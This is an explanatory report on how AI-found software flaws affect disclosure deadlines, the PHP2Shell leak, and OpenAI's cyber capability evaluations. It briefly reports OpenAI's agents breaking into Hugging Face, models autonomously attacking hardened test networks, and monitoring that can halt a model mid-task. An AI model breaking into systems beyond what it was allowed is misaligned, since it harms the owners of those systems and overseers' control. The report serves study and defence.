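| Day 45 | Day 75 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30, before the fix |
| Day 85 | Day 115 | Day 90 | Day 60, before the fix | Day 30, before the fix |
| Day 120 | Day 90, before the fix | Day 90, before the fix | Day 60, before the fix | Day 30, before the fix |

A fast supplier does better under Full 90 than it did before. If it releases a fix on day 10, its users have 80 days to install it before the details come out, instead of 30. Slow suppliers lose the extra month. Full 90 is essentially the rule that failed to speed up suppliers in 2020, although that trial lasted only a year. Any speed-up will therefore probably come from the reductions in 2027 and 2028.

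Silvanovich gives several reasons for the change, all connected with language models. Attackers find and exploit flaws faster, and several people are more likely to find the same one. Attackers can also work out a flaw from its fix so quickly that she calls a delay of zero "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". That assumption is pessimistic for many flaws, since the best agent in CyberBinGym built an exploit from a compiled fix in only 20% of cases. But it is sensible for a supplier, because nobody knows in advance which flaws an agent will manage to exploit.

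The last reason is workload, as Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year. Under the old rule, it often had to exchange several messages with a supplier to agree on whether a flaw was fixed, particularly when the code ran on the supplier's own servers. A set date needs no such agreement, and both sides can automate it.

Few exceptions remain. Project Zero may publish earlier if the supplier asks or if somebody else has already published the details. Flaws that attackers are already using fall under a separate Google policy with a seven-day deadline. Hardware flaws may occasionally get more time. Project Zero waited 216 days before publishing Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors.

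### Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) appeared three days after Project Zero's announcement. Anthropic argues that the usual 90 days made sense when fixes were made at human speed and two people rarely found the same bug. It reports more rediscovery now as models improve, but gives no figures.

| | Project Zero | Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | OpenAI |
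|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline if no fix exists | 90 days, falling to 60 and then 30 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | None |
| Flaw already under attack | 7 days, under Google's policy | 7 days | OpenAI may publish |
| Full details after a fix | On the original deadline | 30 days after the fix | Usually with the maintainer's consent |
| Extensions | Rare, mainly for hardware | 14 days if a fix is making progress | Not needed |
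| No reply from the maintainer | Publication on the deadline | An outside coordinator after 15 days, then publication on the deadline | OpenAI may publish |

Because the shorter deadline starts on 1 January 2027, a serious flaw that Anthropic reports that day can stay private only until 31 January, while one it reports the day before can stay private until 31 March.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives maintainers some influence over the disclosure date. Anthropic generally accepts their view of a flaw's severity, so a maintainer who rates it medium instead of high gains 15 days. Critical infrastructure and flaws in the internet's technical standards can get more time, because nobody can repair those in a month. The policy is less clear about what happens if there is no fix by day 30. Anthropic promises to share "details" then, but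 it links "full technical details" to the release of a patch, so it might publish a less specific warning first.

The new periods do not cover findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, and Anthropic gives no other deadline for them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). These findings probably make up a large share of Anthropic's reports, since most of the reports it had sent by November went to maintainers without passing through an outside firm.

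OpenAI does not commit to strict disclosure dates. It normally publishes only with the maintainer's consent, but reserves the right to publish without it if, for example, attackers are using the flaw or the maintainer has not acted diligently. It may also tell government bodies such as CISA. This suits a volunteer working on a difficult fix, who faces no fixed deadline. But it puts less pressure than Project Zero does on a supplier that would rather do nothing, and outsiders cannot tell when OpenAI will decide to publish without consent.

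### What the law requires

None of these policies is legally binding. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act imposes legal duties on makers of connected products, but its reporting rules apply only once someone is attacking a flaw or a serious incident has occurred. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, since 11 September 2026 a manufacturer that learns of attacks on a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure.

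The manufacturer files each report once, through a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to a national incident response team and normally to ENISA at the same time. The national team passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale, but may delay this in exceptional cases. The option to delay matters because a shared collection of unfixed flaws would be valuable to attackers.

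The duty covers products that were already on the market. Manufacturers must also inform affected users, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. Organisations that support open-source software will have similar duties from 11 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026).

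A flaw that a researcher or an AI system finds in good faith does not have to be reported to the authorities merely because it exists, according to Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Most of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard therefore create no reporting duty unless someone attacks them. The reporting rules set no deadline for the fix, since the 14-day period starts only once a fix or workaround is available. The rules can shorten the time between the first attack and a warning, but they do little to get the fix out before the attack.

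### How rediscovery changes the length of an embargo

An embargo protects users only while nobody hostile knows of the flaw. A simple model shows how much this depends on the rate of rediscovery. The rates here are invented for illustration. Suppose that on any day there is the same small chance, r, that someone else finds the flaw. The chance that nobody has found it after T days is about e^(−rT), so the chance that somebody has is 1 − e^(−rT):

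| Daily chance of rediscovery, r | Within 30 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 26% | 45% | 59% |

Cutting the embargo from 90 days to 30 reduces the chance of rediscovery by 33 percentage points at the higher rate, but by only six points at the lower rate, hardly enough to justify rushing a fix.

The evidence gives only a rough idea of the true rediscovery rate. Before AI systems were finding flaws, *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws and found that rediscovery was more common than the 1–9% reported in earlier studies. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (May 2026), Bagnall estimated that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, are reported more than once. If a third of flaws had a second finder within 90 days, r would be about 0.0045, and the chance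 of rediscovery within 30 days would be about 13%. This is only a plausible middle value, because Bagnall was giving an impression, not a rate measured over 90 days.

Other maintainers describe the same pattern. Clemens Lang of Red Hat, which distributes Linux, wrote on the security mailing list archived by Openwall that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaw while it was still under embargo. Another participant concluded that people should treat any flaw found by a language model as already public. That may be about right for a flaw that a model finds when asked an obvious question, but it goes too far for one that took weeks of expert direction to find.

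In April 2026, Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at the internet company Cloudflare, reported an obvious flaw that let anyone buy goods from an online shop for nothing. He was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Ten other reports in 42 days would mean a rediscovery rate, r, of about 0.24 per day. At that rate, someone else finds the flaw within a week about four times in five, so even a 30-day deadline is far too long. Anand sees the case as part of a wider pattern, and quotes someone who sorts such reports and now gets waves of near-identical ones within days. But this is only one flaw, and he does not say how many of the other ten people used AI. Serious flaws in shops' payment systems also attract many researchers looking for rewards, which could explain some of the reports.

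The model simplifies in other ways too. An easy flaw may have ten finders while a hard one has none for years. The chance of discovery may also jump on the day a company releases a better AI model. Most importantly, a second finder may not be an attacker. If only one in ten finders were hostile, the chance of a hostile one finding the flaw within 90 days at r = 0.01 would be 9%, not 59%. Anand asks how many people found the shop's flaw and kept quiet, which nobody can work out by counting reports.

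### From a fix to an attack

In Anand's second case, the developers of React, a popular toolkit for building websites, had already fixed several flaws and published an explanation. Anand used a language model to build a working exploit from the code changes in 30 minutes. The exploit only stopped his own test application from responding, which is less serious than taking control of a server. He also had expert knowledge and the published explanation to help him. Even so, he says such work used to take skilled people days or weeks, and an exploit like this would be enough for an attacker who only wants to knock a site offline.

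Two flaws in the Linux kernel show how this affects disclosure. Both affected most versions of Linux and let an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it.

The security company Theori found Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel, after one of its researchers had an idea about where to look and an AI tool searched the surrounding code for about an hour. Theori reported the flaw on 23 March 2026, and the kernel's developers had a fix by 1 April. When Theori published the flaw with a working exploit on 29 April, many organisations that package Linux for users still had no update ready. CISA listed the flaw as exploited on 1 May and gave federal agencies until 15 May to install the fix (dates from Borecraft, 2026).

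Publication came 37 days after the report, which is close to the timetable that Project Zero will impose from 2028. The kernel's developers took nine of those days to write the fix. A shorter deadline for them would not have helped, because the problem arose in the following four weeks, when the fix was public but the people who had to pass it on did not yet know how important it was.

Accounts differ on why the warning failed to reach them. In the mailing-list thread *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (2026), one participant on the kernel's side said the report had not stood out and was "hundreds, if not thousands" of reports ago. In the same thread, James (2026) writes that the finders say they gave the kernel's security team a working exploit at the start. Both may be right, since a team that receives so many reports can miss the importance of one even when the evidence is attached.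 In *How the CopyFail disclosure went sideways*, Wilson (2026), who interviewed two of Theori's staff, concludes that "mistakes were made".

Dirty Frag followed a week later. Hyunwoo Kim had reported it, and the Linux distributors had agreed to keep it secret until 12 May. On 7 May someone else published an exploit. The Record reports that Kim then released his own account and exploit the same day, at the maintainers' request, although the distributors had no updates ready. According to InfoQ (2026), one of the two flaws that make up Dirty Frag affected kernels until 10 May, three days after the details were published. Microsoft saw a limited number of attacks within 24 hours of publication.

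The Decoder, following Anand, presents the leak as independent rediscovery. But SiCk, who published the exploit, says in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (2026) that he worked from an already public kernel fix for one of the flaws and did not know about the embargo. He told iTnews that he had not used AI (*Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*). Dirty Frag is therefore poor evidence that AI makes secrets harder to keep, but good evidence that an embargo cannot protect a flaw once the fix is public. To prevent such leaks, Linux developers, who write most of their code in the open, would need either to hold back these fixes or to have updates ready when the code appears.

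### When the deadline comes first

A shorter deadline reduces the risk of rediscovery only if the fix arrives sooner. Suppose r is 0.01 and the supplier needs 90 days whatever the finder does. If the finder publishes on day 30, the chance of rediscovery before then is 26%, but everyone learns of the flaw that day and users face 60 days without a fix. Keeping the flaw secret until the fix is ready would be better, unless users can protect themselves without it, for example by switching off the affected feature.

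Project Zero handled 1,927 flaws between February 2015 and July 2025. Suppliers fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 during the 14-day grace period. Project Zero published the other 60 without a fix. Without the grace period, it would have published 298 unfixed flaws, or 15% instead of 3%, if suppliers had worked no faster. Some suppliers surely took the extra two weeks because they were available, so the true figure would be lower. With a 30-day deadline, the share left unfixed could be much higher.

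Project Zero used to argue that publishing a few unfixed flaws makes little difference to attackers, partly because a fix usually arrives soon after a missed deadline. That argument depends on few flaws being published unfixed. Silvanovich accepts that delaying publication still has some short-term benefit, so she reduces the deadline in steps.

An extreme case occurred four days before her announcement. On 9 November the researcher Sean Bales published 33 alleged flaws in N-central, software that IT companies use to manage their customers' computers, together with code to exploit them. He had given its maker, N-able, no warning. Infosecurity Magazine's *N-able Rushes Out N-central Fixes After 33 Zero-Days Go Public* reports that attackers tried the flaws on decoy systems overnight. N-able took its own hosted service offline and told customers running their own servers to take them offline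 too. By the next day it had released an emergency update, which temporarily disabled the product's remote control.

Bales argues that publication makes suppliers fix problems as fast as possible, and N-able did respond very fast. Its chief executive, John Pagliuca, replies that publishing exploit code before customers can act "hands attackers a head start", and evidence from the decoys supports him. N-able's speed is also weak evidence of how long a complete repair takes, because it is unclear how many of the 33 flaws the first update repaired.

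### Objections to a 30-day deadline

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, warned that under Project Zero's policy software maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". Silvanovich answered that, of the bugs Project Zero reported to them in 2026, volunteers had fixed all but one in under 30 days, and that one took 31. Both statements appear in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*.

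Her answer shows that volunteers can meet the deadline for Project Zero's reports, which are unusually thorough, but not that they could meet it for every report they receive. Only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November had a known patch. The figures for volunteers also leave out commercial suppliers, many of which have to test a fix on dozens of products.

Greg Dahlman, a developer quoted by iTnews, similarly objects that language models have greatly reduced the work of finding and reporting flaws but have reduced the work of fixing them far less, and that a shorter embargo does not close this gap. Anthropic tries to narrow it by including a suggested patch where it can and by agreeing on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many findings.

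Suppliers told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. They also feared that they would end up fixing the flaws it reported before worse ones reported without a deadline, and that suppliers that could not meet the deadline might stop trying. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys considers the objection fair, but says the alternative was "letting attackers set the deadline". That is true where attackers would have found the flaw anyway, but the finder sets the deadline for a flaw that nobody else would have found for a year.

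Project Zero has acknowledged for years that its deadlines distort suppliers' priorities. It would like other researchers to set deadlines too, so that suppliers can go back to ranking flaws by importance. But if every researcher adopts a 30-day deadline, a maintainer with 40 open reports will have 40 deadlines, and ranking the flaws will mean choosing which deadlines to miss.

The two policies differ on whether a flaw's severity should affect the deadline. Anthropic gives serious flaws 30 days and others 45. Silvanovich argues that severity changes how much harm a flaw can do to users but not how likely attackers are to find it. She is probably only partly right about attackers, who look hardest for the flaws most useful to them. And a deadline is meant to limit harm, which depends on both the chance of discovery and the damage that follows. On that reasoning, Anthropic's shorter period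 for serious flaws makes sense, since it helps busy maintainers decide what to repair first.

Project Zero's position has practical advantages. A single date leaves nothing to negotiate, and Claude's severity ratings have often been higher than maintainers'. A rating can also be too low, because it usually describes one flaw on its own. A flaw that reveals only a few bytes of memory looks minor, but an attacker may need it to get past address randomisation and make the picture library's overflow work.

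## What did the PHP flaws of 2026 show?

In the late summer of 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, secretly repaired two serious flaws. They had known about the fault behind one of the flaws since 2024, but it became urgent only when a researcher using an OpenAI model found a way to exploit it. They kept the secret for ten weeks, but it leaked two days before the planned release. Attackers have since made millions of attempts, but few break-ins have been confirmed.

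Researchers call the pair PHP2Shell. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) explains that the older flaw, CVE-2026-109618, occurs when PHP runs out of memory while handling a request. PHP can then leave data half-built and later treat it as complete. CVE-2026-109619 occurs when a fatal error leaves PHP pointing to memory it has already released. Either flaw can let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, even if the website's own code is sound. Both score 9.2 out of 10 for severity.

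### Two years without a repair

In 2024 the security company Quarkslab spent two months auditing PHP's source code, according to The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). A developer whom the Foundation pays to maintain PHP was fixing problems found in the audit when they noticed signs of the memory fault, according to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026), which cites the Foundation's account.

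Nobody knew of a way to attack the flaw, so the security team put clearer problems first. Every proposed fix also had a drawback. Some could have broken existing programs or made servers easier to crash, and others required changes to extensions that outsiders maintain. The team wanted everyone to agree on one fix, but they couldn't. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026) quotes the Foundation as saying that work "stalled and restarted repeatedly over months". The Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors.

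Given what the team knew in 2024, it was reasonable to deal with clearer problems first. But the team should not have left the matter undecided for two years, because the lack of a known exploit did not show that the fault was safe. The Foundation has called the delay a "structural failure". Root.cz's *PHP chce vylepšit bezpečnostní politiku a nasadí více odborníků, auditorů i nástrojů* reports that the Foundation now plans to let the security team decide by majority and to involve the Foundation's leadership earlier in hard cases. These changes should help with deadlocks, but the team also has less time for each report. Since July 2026 it has published 15 CVEs and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

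### Who found what, and when

Press accounts of the discovery contradict each other, mostly because some confuse the day a researcher found a flaw with the day it was reported to PHP. The dates below come from the Foundation's account and from the timelines of two security companies, Calif and Google's Wiz, which OKdiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* (2026) summarises.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Whose account |
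|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif starts auditing PHP with OpenAI's tools | PHP Foundation |
| 1 August | Ryan Austin of Calif finds several ways to attack PHP | Calif |
| 11 August | Calif reports the first flaw, and OpenAI separately reports the same cause | PHP Foundation |
| 15 August | PHP's developers confirm that Calif's demonstration attack works | Calif |
| 19 August | Wiz finds the first flaw | Wiz |
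| 21 August | Calif sends a second report | Calif |
| 24 August | Wiz reports its findings | PHP Foundation and Wiz |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports a further way to attack PHP | PHP Foundation |

Austin identified the flaw on 1 August and reported it on 11 August. Tom's Hardware mistakenly says he identified it on 11 August, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *PHP2Shell* (2026) mistakenly says he reported it on 1 August.

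It is less clear who first found the second flaw. Tom's Hardware credits Wiz, while MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* cites OpenAI's statement that Wiz independently found both. If Calif's report of 21 August concerned the same flaw, Calif was the first to tell PHP. PHP's advisory credits researchers from Calif, Wiz and OpenAI together and doesn't identify who found it first.

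The companies also disagree about how much the AI models contributed. Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz used the same model alongside Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Wiz says a single researcher did in a week what would once have taken a world-class team months, according to Infobae's *OpenAI detecta con IA dos fallas críticas de PHP* (2026). Calif says knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model, and that it used only models available to anyone, according to Constantin's *PHP rushes out emergency patches for two critical bugs AI found first* (2026).

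Other descriptions of Calif's access differ from its own. OpenAI paid for the audit through Patch the Planet, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in open-source software. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, says the programme gives projects access to restricted security models. Calif is better placed to know which models it used. If its account is right, a hostile expert could have bought the same help.

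### Ten weeks of secrecy and a day of leaks

The fix came 71 days after Calif's first report. OpenAI says the fix took that long because it required major changes to PHP's core. Under the 60-day limit that Project Zero will apply from February 2027, the details would have come out on 10 October with no fix ready.

The PHP project planned to release the fix at 14:00 on 22 October (all times are UTC). On the afternoon of 20 October, the two CVE numbers began to circulate online with the wrong release time and severity score, but no technical details. One person who posted them was a self-employed consultant with no link to the companies involved. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that the consultant later apologised and said the claim that there was no embargo came from a contact, who had relied on a contact of her own.

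That evening the project announced the coming fix and moved its release forward by one day. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) says the project moved it by only one day so that distributors who package PHP for users would still have time to prepare. About half an hour after the announcement, Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working. It deleted the video, but copies had already spread.

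At 07:41 the next morning, the software company Chainguard released packages containing the fix, more than six hours early. The Foundation said this let attackers study the compiled fix while most users still could not install it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that he had consulted several researchers and made the fix available to everyone, not only customers.

Several authorities advised organisations to take PHP systems offline until they could update them. Britain's Metropolitan Police, some Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia did so. Australia's cybersecurity agency took down the website that carried its advice on the flaws, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*.

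### How much did the partial details help attackers?

Someone tried to exploit the flaws before the public leak. Amazon recorded an attempt on one of its decoy servers on 17 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. Amazon does not know how the attacker learned of the flaws. Further attempts reached its decoys from about 02:00 on 21 October, and the variety of methods suggested several attackers. It is unclear whether any of these attempts would have worked on a real system.

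Fastly, a company that filters traffic for websites, reports in *PHP2Shell* that it saw no tools named after the flaws for 13 hours after the CVE numbers appeared. The first appeared about eight hours after Calif's video. That timing is consistent with the video having helped, but Fastly declines to say what prompted any tool, and a careful attacker would not name a tool after the flaw. The first tools appeared almost four hours before Chainguard's packages, so the packages cannot explain them.

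So partial details were enough to set people to work, but there is no good evidence that they led to a successful attack. The fix itself revealed much more. VulnCheck built an exploit that got past address randomisation within two days of the release, according to Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil*. Similarly, in July, Searchlight Cyber held back the details of a WordPress flaw for a weekend so that sites could update, according to its *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026). In that time, Calif and another security firm, Hacktron, each reproduced the whole attack.

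Defences can also reveal a flaw. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* criticises an unnamed vendor for switching on protection across its network before the official release, because attackers can test which requests the network blocks and infer the flaw. The point is sound, though Fastly sells similar protection and may be glad to criticise a competitor. The early protection presumably made the vendor's customers somewhat safer and sites without such protection less safe.

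### Versions without a fix

| PHP version | What the PHP project released |
|---|---|
| 8.2 to 8.5 | A new version with the fix |
| 7.4 to 8.1 | Source code for a minimal fix, but no new version |
| 5.4 to 7.3 | Nothing |

Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* (2026) says the source code for versions 7.4 to 8.1 is for people who build PHP themselves. Users of old versions may also get a patched copy from their Linux distribution. This is why some reports say the PHP project offered no fix for version 8.1 or older, while others mention one.

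Almost 73% of PHP installations ran versions that the project no longer supported. About a week after the release, the internet-scanning company Censys counted 32.5 million PHP services that still reported a vulnerable version and 11.2 million that reported a fixed one. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) says updates peaked at about 4.3 million a day on 22 and 23 October, then fell sharply. The count of vulnerable services may be too high, since Linux suppliers often repair PHP without changing its version number. It may also be too low, since more than 60 million other services did not report a version.

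### Confirmed attacks

Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the release and millions soon afterwards. The first well-documented successes came on 24 October, when attackers ran commands 35 times on three decoy servers belonging to a researcher at the AI company Perplexity. Clubic's *PHP2Shell* notes that he had set up the servers to make attacks easier. Two days later, CISA added both flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. CISA counts attacks on decoys as exploitation, so the listing did not show that anyone had broken into a real system.

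The best evidence of real break-ins comes from the security company Dream. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) reports Dream's finding that Chinese attackers broke into 25 servers in a campaign that began on 23 October. They targeted Palo Alto Networks firewalls running outdated software, some of them at organisations linked to the US government. They combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw to gain full control. In at least one case, they got in through a management page that the owner should never have exposed to the internet. Palo Alto Networks' researchers had earlier reported that attackers used PHP2Shell to break into a European government's systems, but withdrew the claim because they could not confirm how the attackers got in.

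About three weeks after the release, ITPro had counted only a handful of confirmed break-ins. More may come to light, since victims often take weeks or months to investigate and report an intrusion. The attack is difficult because address randomisation hinders it and the attacker must know the exact version and build of PHP on the target, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). Some experts therefore think the alarm was exaggerated.

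### OpenAI's five-stage proposal

On the day of the release, OpenAI proposed a procedure for serious flaws in software that many other products depend on. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* describes its five stages, shown here beside what happened with PHP:

| Stage | Proposed work | What happened with PHP |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm and repair | Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, build a fix and use AI models to look for ways round it | AI tools helped to check reports and reproduce attacks, while people made the decisions |
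| Prepare affected organisations | Distributors adapt the fix, hosting companies test temporary defences and security companies write filters | Distributors received the fix early |
| Involve governments | Responders bring in the relevant agencies | OpenAI and its partners contacted the White House, CISA and foreign agencies |
| Widen the circle | Maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators | The Foundation sent advance notice the day before the release |
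| Support deployment | Responders publish guidance and help operators install the fix | OpenAI published a tool for checking PHP versions |

Whether an organisation hears about a flaw early depends on how far it protects others, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can keep sensitive information safe. Comparable organisations should get equal treatment, and the maintainers have the final say. Each organisation receives only what its job requires. One might get a list of traces an attack leaves in network logs, while another gets a working exploit. Responders would reconsider the timetable if attackers started using the flaw, if it leaked, if a public code change revealed it, or if slow repair put users at greater risk.

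The PHP leak shows how hard these rules would be to apply. The consultant was at least two steps away from anyone with authorised access, so no test of official recipients would have covered the consultant's post. Attaching a written embargo notice to every message might have helped more. Stricter selection would not have stopped Calif's accident either, since whoever finds a flaw already knows about it. Chainguard had a good reason for early access because its customers needed packages ready on the day.

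Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* blames a rush among insiders to publish first. Akamai, which also sells web security, points out that embargoes have no legal force and work only if people choose to respect them. Embargoes would still be voluntary under OpenAI's proposal.

Early warning probably still did more good than harm. Distributors could not have packaged the fix in time without it, and the leak moved the release by only one day. But each further organisation warned brings less benefit than the last and adds to the risk of a leak. OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators how to balance this benefit against the risk, and how to repair old versions that no longer get updates. It has also asked whether owners might use a flaw to repair machines they can no longer log in to.

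### Did the audit create the danger?

Tom's Hardware mentions a less flattering view of the audit, that without AI perhaps nobody would ever have exploited the flaws, so they were effectively harmless. This view has some support. The flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade with no known attack, and the developers who knew of one of them had not found a way to exploit it. Wiz says that building the exploit by hand was close to the limit of what people could do in practice.

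OpenAI responds that attackers would soon have had similar tools, and it calls the time before then the "Defender's Window". The dates in August partly support this, since three teams found the same flaw within 19 days. But OpenAI was funding Calif's audit, and both Calif and Wiz have expert staff, so the three teams were not a random sample.

Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* describes a late October test in which five AI models were given a working exploit and asked to adapt it to a different website running on an isolated machine. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. The other three, all open models that anyone can run without supervision, failed. One of them, GLM 5.3, ran code locally but had not broken into the website after more than 20 hours. This is one company's test on one target, but adapting a finished exploit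 should be easier than finding the flaw and writing the exploit from scratch, so attackers who relied on open models would probably not have discovered PHP2Shell in 2026.

Well-funded attackers can also misuse commercial models, as the groups in Anthropic's reports did, or hire people who know PHP as well as Austin does. Leaving the fault alone would have been safe only if none of them found it. The audit was almost certainly worthwhile for anyone who could install the fix in October. For owners of servers running PHP 7.3 or older, it turned an unlikely threat into an immediate one. A longer embargo would have helped them only if someone had used the time to write fixes for those versions.

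## How do evaluations judge a model's cyber capability?

Calif says its researcher used a publicly available model to find a way to attack PHP. Developers decide who gets such models partly from evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do that they usually run before release. Evaluations should also help them decide whether to release a model at all and with which safeguards. Existing tests can show fairly convincingly that a model has reached a certain level of ability. They are much weaker evidence that a model falls short of that level, or of how it would perform against a company with people watching for intruders.

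### Matching the test to the stage

Each stage of an attack needs its own kind of test. To measure how well models find flaws, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company uses SEC-bench Pro, in which a model looks for 183 known flaws in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. The later stages need other tests:

| Stage | Typical test | What a success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
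| Finding flaws | SEC-bench Pro | Whether anyone could exploit the flaw |
| Building exploits | ExploitGym, ExploitBench, CyberBinGym | Whether an attacker could reach a real target |
| Attacking a whole network | AISI's cyber ranges | Whether defenders would stop the attack |
| Helping a less skilled person | People attempt a task with and without the model | Whether the model could do it alone |

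Most users of a public model are not expert attackers, so the last row matters a great deal for release. It is awkward to test because it needs human volunteers. A model that can complete an attack alone can help a novice, who only has to ask. Even a model that fails alone may get a person past the one obstacle that was stopping them.

OpenAI relies largely on judgement to assess a model's cyber capability. For Astra, it considered three disasters: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of industrial controls, and a break-in at international financial institutions that costs billions of dollars. For each, it assessed how much the model would reduce the expertise, time, money and effort that attackers need.

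### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to add safeguards once a model reaches certain levels of ability. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* explains that a model can reach High in either of two ways. It may be able to build remote exploits for unknown flaws that work even where the target is well defended. Or it may give an attacker substantial help with a complicated, hard-to-detect break-in at a company or industrial site that is meant to have real-world effects.

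A model reaches Critical if it can, "without human intervention", find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches Critical if someone can give it nothing but a general aim and it then works out "novel strategies" for attacking a hardened target and carries out the whole attack.

The main difference is that a Critical model does the work itself, while a model can be rated High for helping a skilled intruder. Critical also requires safeguards during development, because a model with these abilities could do damage before anyone outside the company has used it. Neither level corresponds to a benchmark score, so someone has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a "hardened" one must be.

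### From GPT-5.3-Codex to Astra

OpenAI first treated a model as having High cyber capability in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It was already planning as though each new model might reach that level, so the decision was probably partly a precaution.

Six months later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and the company had then paused some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave both the incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards throughout training. On 1 September, it named Astra its first Critical model.

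The most relevant evidence came from OpenAI's own experts, who tested Astra on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra could divide the work among up to 64 subordinate agents. It produced a browser exploit in 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual mitigations. Astra needed another 12 hours to make the exploit work on the official release. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours.

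Other tests showed a large improvement over OpenAI's previous model. Irregular ran the first two in this table, and OpenAI ran the third:

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber: attacks on real products | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench: long attacks solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Sandbox Bench: software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

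OpenAI described Astra as able to exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems, which matches the first condition. The published evidence for "many" is thin. It consists of one browser, one operating system and Irregular's results, which included zero-day attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases but no success against a fully hardened target. Still, calling the model Critical was the safer choice. Wrongly calling it High would have meant releasing a dangerous model with weaker protection, whereas wrongly calling it Critical mainly slows users down and limits their access.

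OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September despite the designation, but reserved its most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers at first and for vetted defenders later. It also added monitoring that can stop the model mid-task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that these safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models that followed on 22 September, had only a High designation, so OpenAI gave them the same safeguards as the previous generation.

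### A harder range, solved at once

On 1 December, three months after the designation, AISI published stronger evidence on the second condition. The results came from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much better security than The Last Ones. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that blocks malicious programs. AISI did not plant a route for attackers. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models were given only their objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research section, and had to work out everything else.

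| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

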